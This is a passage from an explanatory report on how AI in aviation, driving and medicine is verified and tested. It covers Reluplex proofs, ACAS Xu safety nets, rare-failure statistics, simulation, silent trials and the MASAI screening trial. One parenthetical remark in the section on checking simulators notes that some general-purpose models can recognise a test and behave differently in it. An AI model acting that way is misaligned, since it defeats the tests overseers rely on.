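Guy Katz and colleagues tried to rule out such errors with mathematical proof. Their 2017 program, Reluplex, checks whether a network can ever violate a given property. Each node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Knowing which nodes output zero would reduce the network to linear equations that a standard algorithm can solve. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of these two cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by considering a node's two cases separately only when the calculation requires it.

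Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks. One was that the network advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A proof of this property covers every position in the stated region, including those between test points. Most of the properties held, but Reluplex found inputs that violated some and ran out of time on others.

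A proof of this kind is stronger than any number of tests, but it covers only the properties someone specified. A network could satisfy all ten and still disagree with the table in many other situations. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the size of the network. According to Christensen and colleagues, a 2023 comparison of methods for collision avoidance found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

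#### A lookup table of known errors

Christensen and colleagues guarantee agreement with the table more simply, by storing the network's mistakes. They train a network on the table, run it on every entry, and save each situation in which it chooses the wrong advisory, together with the right one. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. They call the combination of network and list a *safety net*, an idea that Damour and colleagues had applied to ACAS Xu in 2021.

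They tested the method on two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which gives turns, and VCAS, which gives climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors to store, in total (calculated from the rows above) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
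| Size of the error list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.) The paper's headline figure, that the networks represent at least 97% of the data correctly, comes from these averages. It measures how well the networks memorised the table, since Christensen and colleagues used the same data for training, validation and testing. Reusing the data would normally break a basic rule of machine learning, but it is reasonable here because the table contains every situation for which they claim a correct answer. The guarantee does not depend on the 97%, because a less accurate network would only need a longer list of errors.

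The memory saving is less impressive than it looks because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 gigabytes that a real ACAS X table needs, although HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. Their safety nets keep only the best advisory for each situation. A plain list of those advisories, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but the HCAS networks alone would still be larger than the plain HCAS list.

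Compression would matter more for a full-size system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, against fewer than 54,000 in HCAS. At the same error rate, each network would leave about 4 million errors to store. The researchers call their work a demonstration of the method and warn against treating its sizes as estimates for a certified product. In their tests on a powerful workstation, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond. The system needs only one answer a second, but the W-shaped process would still require a speed test on the aircraft's own computer.

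#### Between the grid points

The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. HCAS has a point for every 9 degrees of bearing (the direction of the other aircraft), and the safety net rounds to the nearest one, so it treats an aircraft at 4 degrees as if it were at 0. At a distance of 5,000 feet, rounding by up to 4.5 degrees can misplace the other aircraft by nearly 400 feet. An error of that size could matter, because aviation authorities commonly define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

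The original system reduces this problem by blending the scores of neighbouring points. The safety net cannot do so because it has discarded the scores. It may therefore give a different advisory from the original system between points in the table, even though the two agree at every point.

Damour and colleagues went further in this respect. They divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Any box for which the tools could not confirm this went into the safety net. This method covers the space between the points, but they applied it to only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues covered every point in two larger tables and left the space between the points for later work.

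Both methods treat the table as correct. If its designers misjudged how pilots respond, a perfect copy will repeat the mistake. A network can also disagree with the table for a second and still keep the aircraft apart, because it gives another advisory a second later. In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer therefore analyzed whole encounters, calculating which positions the aircraft could reach by following the networks' advice. They proved for HCAS and VCAS that certain encounters could not end in a near collision. The proofs depend on assumptions about how the aircraft move, but they cover whether the aircraft stay apart, whereas an agreement rate of 99.65% does not show whether the remaining errors occur in harmless situations or just before a collision.

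Even with a perfect safety net, a developer would not yet have a route to approval in Europe. A wrong advisory from ACAS X could be catastrophic, so the system would exceed EASA's limit on criticality.

### Models without a complete specification

The safety net works because HCAS and VCAS have a few inputs, a finite table and a known answer for every entry. Other networks that imitate a trusted calculation, possibly including Collins Aerospace's altitude tool, could use a similar method. The runway detector could not, because no trusted program could supply the right answers and there are too many possible images for anyone to list the model's errors. Even for small colour images, 224 pixels on each side, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

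Formal verification is still possible for image models, but it proves much less. A developer might prove that the model would still detect the runway in one particular photograph if the brightness of any pixel changed by up to 1%. That is useful evidence of stability, but it does not cover a photograph of another runway. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they currently work only for such local checks. For everything else, the developer has to rely on test data and on an argument that the data represent the ODD.

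A language model is even harder to specify. If a mechanic asks one how to fit a wheel, many answers could be correct, and changing a single word could make any of them dangerous. But part of the answer may have a complete specification. The maintenance manual gives the correct tightness for each bolt, so the system could copy that number from a database and leave only the explanation to the model. The developer could then check the most dangerous part of the answer exhaustively, much as Christensen and colleagues checked their table.

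Most companies would build such a product on a model someone else trained. EASA allows this, but the applicant must compare the model's original purpose and operating conditions with the new ones. If the supplier's documents do not show that the training met the relevant objectives, the applicant must show it some other way, which would be difficult without access to the training data.

EASA also tells applicants to deactivate any functions of a ready-made model that they do not use. An engineer can do this with a model that has separate parts for detecting runways and reading signs. It is harder with a general-purpose language model, which uses largely the same weights to explain a repair, write a poem and make up a part number. The applicant can restrict the model's inputs and filter its outputs, but the unwanted abilities remain in the model.

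## Simulation and the limits of testing

Developers who cannot prove that a model is correct have to test it, and the rarer a failure must be, the more testing they need. Suppose a system has probability p of failing in each hour of use. The probability of n hours without a failure is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

When p × n is 3, this comes to about 5%. If a system has run for n hours without failing, its developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

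A developer needs 3,000 failure-free test hours to show that a system meets aviation's most lenient target, one failure in 1,000 hours. The strictest target, one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to complete them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then repairs the fault, the earlier hours strictly no longer count, because they belong to a different version.

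The rule also assumes that the failure rate is constant, that hours are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that test conditions match those in service. Tests of trained models often violate these assumptions. For example, 3,000 hours of driving in one sunny month provide much weaker evidence about a pedestrian detector than 3,000 hours spread over a year.

### Two calculations of how much testing is enough

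In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe one failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They assumed that the software is equally likely to fail on every input and that tests run at the speed of real use. If the failure rate changed during a flight, they would need even more testing.

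Butler and Finelli also examined three ways around the problem. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, six rounds of repairs had reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. At that pace, they calculated, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

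Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. This works only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent versions would. That somewhat weakens the case for developing two separate parts at DAL B in place of DAL A. A short test can't settle whether versions are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, yet the system would be over 300 times less reliable than if the versions failed independently.

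The remaining option is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found this could work for slow systems. If software handles one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Much medical software is about this slow. But the test would still need over 400 million inputs, and for a diagnostic model each input must come from a patient with a confirmed diagnosis.

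Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is fairly modest. He and Lorenzo Strigini also showed that someone whose only evidence is that a program has run for n hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of running another n hours without failure.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did similar calculations for cars, using American crash rates from 2013:

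| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event, to show that the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that a car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The shorter distance is based on 95% confidence, and the longer one also requires an 80% chance of detecting an improvement over human drivers if it exists. Kalra and Paddock assumed that the risk is the same on every mile and that the human death rate is known exactly. A real comparison would need even more driving, because the human rate is uncertain and had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Driverless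 taxi fleets have since driven on the scale of 275 million miles, but with passengers on board.

The table also shows a problem with grading systems by severity, which is that severe harms are usually rarer than mild ones, so testing provides the least evidence about the harms that matter most. For example, a developer can measure a car's rate of minor crashes in months and still know almost nothing about its rate of deaths.

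### Making rare events common

A simulator helps because many copies can run at once, faster than real time, and a crash hurts nobody. Developers can also skip the uneventful hours and simulate only the moments when something might go wrong.

The simplest method is a *scenario library*, a fixed set of situations such as a child running out from behind a parked van at various speeds. Everyone can repeat the same tests, which makes comparisons easy. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) points out that developers can tune a car to do well in a fixed set, and that nobody knows how closely the set matches real traffic. Neither a library nor a program that searches for the worst case gives a failure rate, because neither accounts for how often each situation occurs.

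To estimate a failure rate, engineers can generate situations at random, with the frequencies they have in real traffic. This is called *Monte Carlo simulation*. It needs a very large number of runs when failures are rare, so engineers often use *importance sampling*. They deliberately make dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / f\*(xᵢ)

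Here xᵢ is the i-th simulated situation, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. The function f gives how likely the situation is in real traffic, and f\* gives how likely it is in the simulator. If the simulator makes a situation 50,000 times as common as it is in real traffic, each failure in that situation counts as 1/50,000 of a failure.

Suppose that in one of every 100,000 crossings a pedestrian steps out less than a second in front of a car, and that the car hits half of these pedestrians and no others. The true rate is 5 collisions per million crossings. Plain simulation would need about 19 million crossings to estimate this rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. If engineers instead make the pedestrian step out late in half of the simulated crossings, the car hits someone in a quarter of all runs, and each collision is weighted by 1/50,000 to correct for the extra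 late steps. This gives the same estimate of 5 per million (1/4 × 1/50,000), to the same precision, in about 290 runs.

Needing so few runs depends on knowing where the failures are. If the car also failed to see one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary crossings, the true collision rate would be about 21 times as high. The 290 runs include only about 145 ordinary crossings, so there is a 99% chance that none would reveal the problem. Plain simulation would have produced nearly 2,000 of these collisions.

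Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to cars that cut in front of an automated car. Using 403,581 lane changes from a road study in Michigan, they fitted a statistical model to the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap behind it and the time left before a collision. Their program repeatedly shifted the gap and the time towards more dangerous values and kept the shifts that produced the most useful failures. They needed 4,020 simulated miles instead of 47.1 million to estimate the crash rate to within 20% with 80% confidence.

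Much of that reduction came from leaving out the miles between lane changes. For conflicts, in which the cars came too close but did not necessarily touch, the total reduction was about 2,800-fold. Importance sampling contributed only a factor of 16 by cutting the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364. The resulting crash rate was precise, but the simulated car was only an approximate model of a 2011 Volvo's emergency braking combined with cruise control.

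Failure probability is harder to estimate for longer tasks, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) explain in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. A drive through a city contains thousands of random events, and the correction for a run is the product of the corrections for each event. If each correction is off by a factor of two in either direction, the product over 100 events can vary enormously, and a handful of runs may determine the estimate. Their method adapts the disturbances to the system's state at each moment. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, recommends first finding the region where failures are likely, then concentrating tests there and calculating a limit on the failure rate.

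Levy and Perl propose a method for certifying AI that extrapolates from test results. It makes small random changes to an input, records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely, and fits a bell curve to these scores. The tail of the curve gives the probability of an error, even if none occurred in the tests. On small collision-avoidance networks, the results were within 1% of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

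But a curve that fits where errors are common enough to count may still be wrong where they are extremely rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve, for instance when a language model's input contains typing errors. To extend the result from individual inputs to a whole category, they use a standard inequality that limits the sampling error. At 95% confidence, it requires about 18,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point and would require nearly two billion billion for a margin of 10⁻⁹.

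### Thirty billion simulated flight hours

Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much simulation can contribute under good conditions. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. With some 75 million flight hours a year, that is roughly one collision every nine years, which is too few to show whether ACAS X is safer than the current system, TCAS. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) describes the safety studies that the US aviation regulator requires, which draw on flight tests and computer simulation.

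The simulations rely on an *encounter model*. Engineers use radar recordings to measure how often aircraft fly at particular heights and speeds, how they turn and climb, and how these quantities depend on each other. A computer then draws new encounters from these statistics. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built such a model for encounters where air traffic control is likely to intervene. The laboratory drew 500,000 encounters from the model to test the latest version of TCAS.

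EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a much larger test. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, adapted the Lincoln model using over 12 million flight hours of European radar data. In some of the recorded encounters, pilots had already swerved because of a TCAS instruction, so the engineers removed the effect of those swerves. They then simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. This was feasible because they simulated only the minute or so before the aircraft were closest. For example, if aircraft came that close once in 100,000 flight hours, 300,000 encounters would represent 30 billion hours.

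The engineers ran each encounter with ACAS Xa and again with TCAS. This makes the comparison much more precise than two separate samples would be, and it also reveals near collisions that a system causes. When pilots followed the instructions, EUROCONTROL put the added safety benefit of ACAS Xa at 16% to 24%, and the new system gave about 60% fewer instructions. It was not better everywhere. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was more effective if both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also gave an instruction in only 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS, although the missing ones involved aircraft converging very slowly and did not make the simulated flights less safe. (These results are for the original ACAS Xa logic and not for neural networks that imitate it.)

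Thirty billion hours of simulation are weaker evidence than thirty billion hours of flying, because the simulator can combine speeds, heights and turns in new ways but cannot produce a kind of event that is absent from the data. By the rule of three, an event that never occurred in 12 million recorded hours could still occur as often as once in 4 million hours. Thirty billion real hours might then include as many as 7,500 such events, while the simulation would include none. EUROCONTROL did not model future traffic either, and it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service.

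Human behaviour is another source of error. In 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but a controller had told the first crew to descend, and both aircraft descended. EUROCONTROL's tests now include encounters like that one, as well as cases in which one pilot ignores the instruction. In those cases ACAS Xa added a safety benefit of about 47%.

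The reaction time assumed for pilots can also decide the result of a simulation. The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots respond within five seconds. For ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters and air taxis, NASA simulated about 7 million encounters between uncrewed cargo aircraft and other traffic, with a pilot who could take up to 19 seconds to respond. At the simulated climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute, a pilot who responds 14 seconds later gains over 230 feet less height, which is more than twice the 100-foot vertical limit for a near collision.

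### Simulated roads

Carmakers often build simulations by altering real events. In 2021, Waymo researchers led by John Scanlon reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that had happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, over ten years. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's driving system in control of one of the vehicles. The system replaced the driver who had started the crash in 52 simulations and avoided the crash in all of them. It replaced the other driver in 39 simulations, avoiding 32 crashes and making four less severe. The remaining three, in which another vehicle struck it from behind, were unchanged.

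Any car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would start few of these crashes, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. The second is better evidence of the system's ability to avoid danger. In a follow-up study of 16 of the crashes, Waymo compared its system with a model of a human driver who is sober and never looks away. Waymo's system prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. The comparison is suitably strict, but a difference of two crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's system is better than such a driver.

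Replays also cannot show how other people on the road might have reacted if the car had braked earlier than the original driver did. The simulator has to model their behavior, and if the modeled drivers are more polite than real ones, the automated car will look safer than it is.

Developers also build simulators out of trained models. A *world model* learns from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would pick up next, given what the car does. The British company Wayve presented one called GAIA-1 in 2023. Its successor, GAIA-2, released in March 2025, generates matching video for several cameras and lets engineers choose the weather, road type and movements of other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser measurements, and can show events that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as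 a tornado or an elephant in the road.

World models address a weakness of older simulators, in which engineers had to draw every object by hand and the images often looked too clean. But a world model is itself a trained model with unknown errors, like the system it is used to test. If it draws a flooded road with the wrong reflections, a car may pass the test by recognising reflections that real floods don't produce. World models can help engineers find failures, but they don't give reliable frequencies for rare events, so estimating how often those failures would happen requires other data.

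### Simulated patients

Medicine has an older example of a regulator accepting simulation in place of another kind of test. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, and an *artificial pancreas* measures their blood glucose and calculates how much insulin to pump into them. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death. Developers used to test the dosing algorithms on animals before people.

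In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of algorithms that control insulin pumps. The simulator is a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body after a meal. Its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) differ in characteristics such as sensitivity to insulin. A developer connects the algorithm to a virtual patient through a simulated sensor and pump, with realistic errors in both, and checks how often glucose goes too high or too low. These tests will quickly reveal if an algorithm works for the average patient but endangers a few unusually sensitive children, a problem that a trial on a few dogs might miss.

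The FDA had good reasons to accept this. Researchers understand glucose fairly well, the equations came from measurements on people, and the algorithm handles only a few numbers. The next step was also a small human trial with doctors watching, so an error in the simulator was unlikely to kill anyone. None of these reasons would apply to a simulated patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot.

Even so, the first version of the model was probably weakest at low glucose levels, where mistakes are most dangerous. In 2013, after new research on how insulin acts when glucose is already low, the developers changed that part of the model and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A later version also varies patients' sensitivity to insulin over the day. An algorithm that passed in 2008 had therefore not been tested under some of the conditions that make night-time lows hard to prevent.

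### Checking the simulator

Engineers *verify* that a simulator carries out its equations correctly and *validate* that those equations describe the real world well enough. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that their accelerated simulation gave the same conflict rate as a plain one, which verifies the sampling but does not show whether either simulation matches a real road.

EUROCONTROL's engineers checked that the simulated encounters were realistic, that their statistics resembled those of recorded encounters, and that the safety results were close to those from a 2008 model. Lincoln Laboratory and another outside organisation analysed samples with their own simulators. Researchers compared the 2013 version of the diabetes simulator with 96 glucose traces from 24 patients and found a good match.

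Engineers can best judge a simulator for testing a model that interprets images by whether the model makes the same mistakes on simulated scenes as on real ones. Suppose they rebuild 1,000 real street scenes in the simulator, and a pedestrian detector misses someone in 20 of the real scenes and 20 of the simulated ones. The error rates match, but if the detector fails on both versions of only two scenes, the simulator is nearly useless for finding which situations are dangerous.

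A system can pass in a simulator and fail outside it for several reasons. The dangerous situation may be missing, as in the example of the 7,500 events. The simulator may leave out something that affects people, as when Boeing moved the 737 MAX's tail but omitted the alarms that real crews would hear. Developers who repair every failure they find in a simulator also gradually fit the system to that simulator, much as they can overuse a test set, so they need to keep some scenarios back. (Some general-purpose models can even recognise a test and behave differently in it.)

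Simulators are also hardest to validate for collisions, where accuracy matters most. Engineers can compare simulated near misses with thousands of real ones, but they have few real collisions to use for comparison. They have to assume that a simulator accurate for common events is also accurate for rare ones, which is the same kind of extrapolation that Butler and Finelli warned against.

### How good the simulator has to be

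Medical engineers decide how much validation a simulator needs by considering what would happen if it were wrong. Their main standard is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. A company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model to answer it. It then assesses the *model risk*, which combines how much the simulation influences the decision compared with other evidence and how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. The higher the risk, the more demanding its goals should be for checking the code, estimating numerical errors and comparing the results with real measurements.

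The same simulator can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. If a company uses the diabetes simulator to choose between two early designs, a mistake loses it a few months. If the simulator helps decide whether a supervised human trial can begin, it needs to match real patients fairly well, especially at low glucose. If a company wanted to sell a pump based on simulation alone, an error could kill users, so the evidence for the simulator's accuracy would have to be far stronger.

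The FDA adopted this approach in its November 2023 guidance on computational modelling in device submissions, which lists eight kinds of evidence that can support a model's credibility. Neither document says how closely a simulation must match reality. The company proposes and justifies the goals, and the FDA can disagree. This flexibility is sensible for models of things as different as a heart valve and a glucose curve, but it leaves a company with an incentive to understate the simulation's influence.

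The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes standalone machine learning models, so it would not apply to a patient simulator trained only on records. The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI in decisions about drugs covers learned models and combines influence and consequence in the same way. A learned simulator needs at least as much comparison with reality as one based on physics or physiology, because engineers cannot inspect its equations to judge where it might go wrong.

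## Trials in the setting of use

Because a simulator can leave out something important, developers also need the in-domain testing that NIST recommends. A cautious developer does it in steps, beginning with those that cannot hurt anyone:

| Step | What happens | What it can reveal that earlier steps cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Researchers run the model on old records from hospitals that supplied no training data | Whether the model works only on data like its training data |
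| Silent running | The model processes live data, but nobody making decisions sees its output | Late or missing data, changed file formats, a different mix of patients |
| Small supervised use | A few trained users act on the output while somebody checks each case | How people use the system and how it affects the rest of their work |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients get the system | Whether patients do better with it than without it |
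| Staged expansion | More sites adopt the system, and its developer checks the results before each extension | Rare failures and differences between sites |

Carmakers can follow similar steps. In silent running, a person drives while the software calculates what it would have done. In supervised use, the software drives and a person sits ready to take over. The company can then remove that person on a few streets before doing so on others.

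### Silent running

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely at this step. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. The researchers measured its accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

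The model's AUC was 0.90 on images kept out of training. The researchers then ran it silently at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020, where its AUC on 523 new kidneys was 0.50. At the threshold they had chosen, it flagged every kidney as blocked.

The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEGs, which lose some detail when compressed, and the new ones were PNGs, which do not. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model with the added data and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys. Its AUC reached 0.91, but it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys without a blockage.

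A doctor would soon notice a tool that flags every patient. If a format change made the model miss one blockage in ten, doctors would be much less likely to notice in ordinary use, but the researchers could find the problem in a silent trial because they compare every prediction with what happened later.

Silent running can also expose a badly designed earlier test. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models inside hospital record systems, gives the example of researchers who select patients using information that is not yet available when the model makes its prediction. They might test a model that runs on admission, for instance, but exclude everyone who went home within a day. The hospital cannot exclude those patients in live use, because nobody knows on admission who they will be.

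Hospitals have used silent running for quite different tools. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a length-of-stay prediction model on 1,052 admissions over six months. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team hid an X-ray tool's output from radiologists and used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare a safety case.

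A silent trial cannot show how doctors would respond to the output. It can also make a good model look worse than it is. If the model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and doctors who have not seen the prediction treat the patient in time, the researchers may count a correct warning as a false alarm.

There is also no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers conduct these trials and what they measure. A hospital that hears a product has passed a silent trial therefore needs to ask how long the trial ran, which patients it covered, and what result would have counted as failure.

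### Two failures from the field

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

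At the threshold studied, the model raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. This last figure is the most important because an alert adds little when a patient is already on antibiotics.

Part of the problem was that the model used doctors' orders as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 2022 Epic changed the model to rely less on such data, adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 0.63 therefore applies to an older version. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the older model did no better than chance once they excluded predictions made after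 doctors had begun to act. Anyone testing a warning system can use the same check.

Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes, was about as accurate as specialists in laboratory tests. Emma Beede and colleagues then observed its use in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019, and published their findings in 2020. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the images. The tool rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to assess, often because the room was too bright. Most of the clinics had no room they could properly darken. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

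Rejecting a poor image is sensible because a guess could miss the disease, but the clinics then had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere. For some patients, that meant a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part. An accuracy test on good images could not have revealed these problems.

This result is also old. In 2022 Google and Thai researchers reported on nearly 8,000 patients at nine clinics, where the tool detected 91% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 95% of the others. The early problems were largely in how the tool fitted into a clinic, and finding them took only a few months of observation in a small number of clinics.

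### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can take over part of a safety-critical job. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two.

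Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary double reading. Without randomisation, the women or radiologists who used the software might have differed from the rest. The researchers checked the first 80,033 women and found no sign that the new method was missing cancers.

More detections alone would not have settled whether the method was safe. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results with their colleagues in January. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, sets them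 beside the trial's earlier findings:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading.

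The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than that of double reading. The measured ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the upper limit is below 1.20, but the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction as a finding, although the difference was only about 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women and could easily be due to chance.

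The other doubt concerns the extra cancers found by screening with AI. It detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating those would only hurt her. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Measuring either would take many more years of follow-up.

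Even with these gaps, MASAI is a good model for testing a system whose errors can kill. The researchers removed a human check only under trial conditions, checked for harm partway through, and waited two years for the outcome that would show missed cancers.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a larger German study published in January 2025, found a similar gain in ordinary practice among 463,094 women at 12 sites. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study is weaker evidence than MASAI that AI caused the gain, but it shows that the benefit is not confined to one Swedish programme.

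### Trials with weaker or null results

Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 published trials of medical AI reported a positive main result. The share may be this high partly because of what researchers chose to measure, and because some disappointing trials were never published. In one colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people developed cancer.

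TRICORDER, a British trial reported in 2025, tested a stethoscope with software that detects heart failure and two other heart conditions. About half of 205 general practices received the device, but they did not diagnose significantly more heart failure than the others. Patients examined with the stethoscope were about twice as likely to get a diagnosis as similar patients elsewhere, but many practices had largely stopped using it within a year. A laboratory test would have measured how well the device detects heart failure, but not whether doctors kept using it.

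In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, reported on a tool that uses a language model to review clinicians' notes and warn of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed records from the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Most patients had minor illnesses that get better anyway, so a benefit to the few with serious illness could be hard to detect.

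An earlier trial on written cases found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models might help doctors more, but the trial still shows why a developer cannot infer how well doctors will do with a model from how well the model does alone.

### How far to go before wide use

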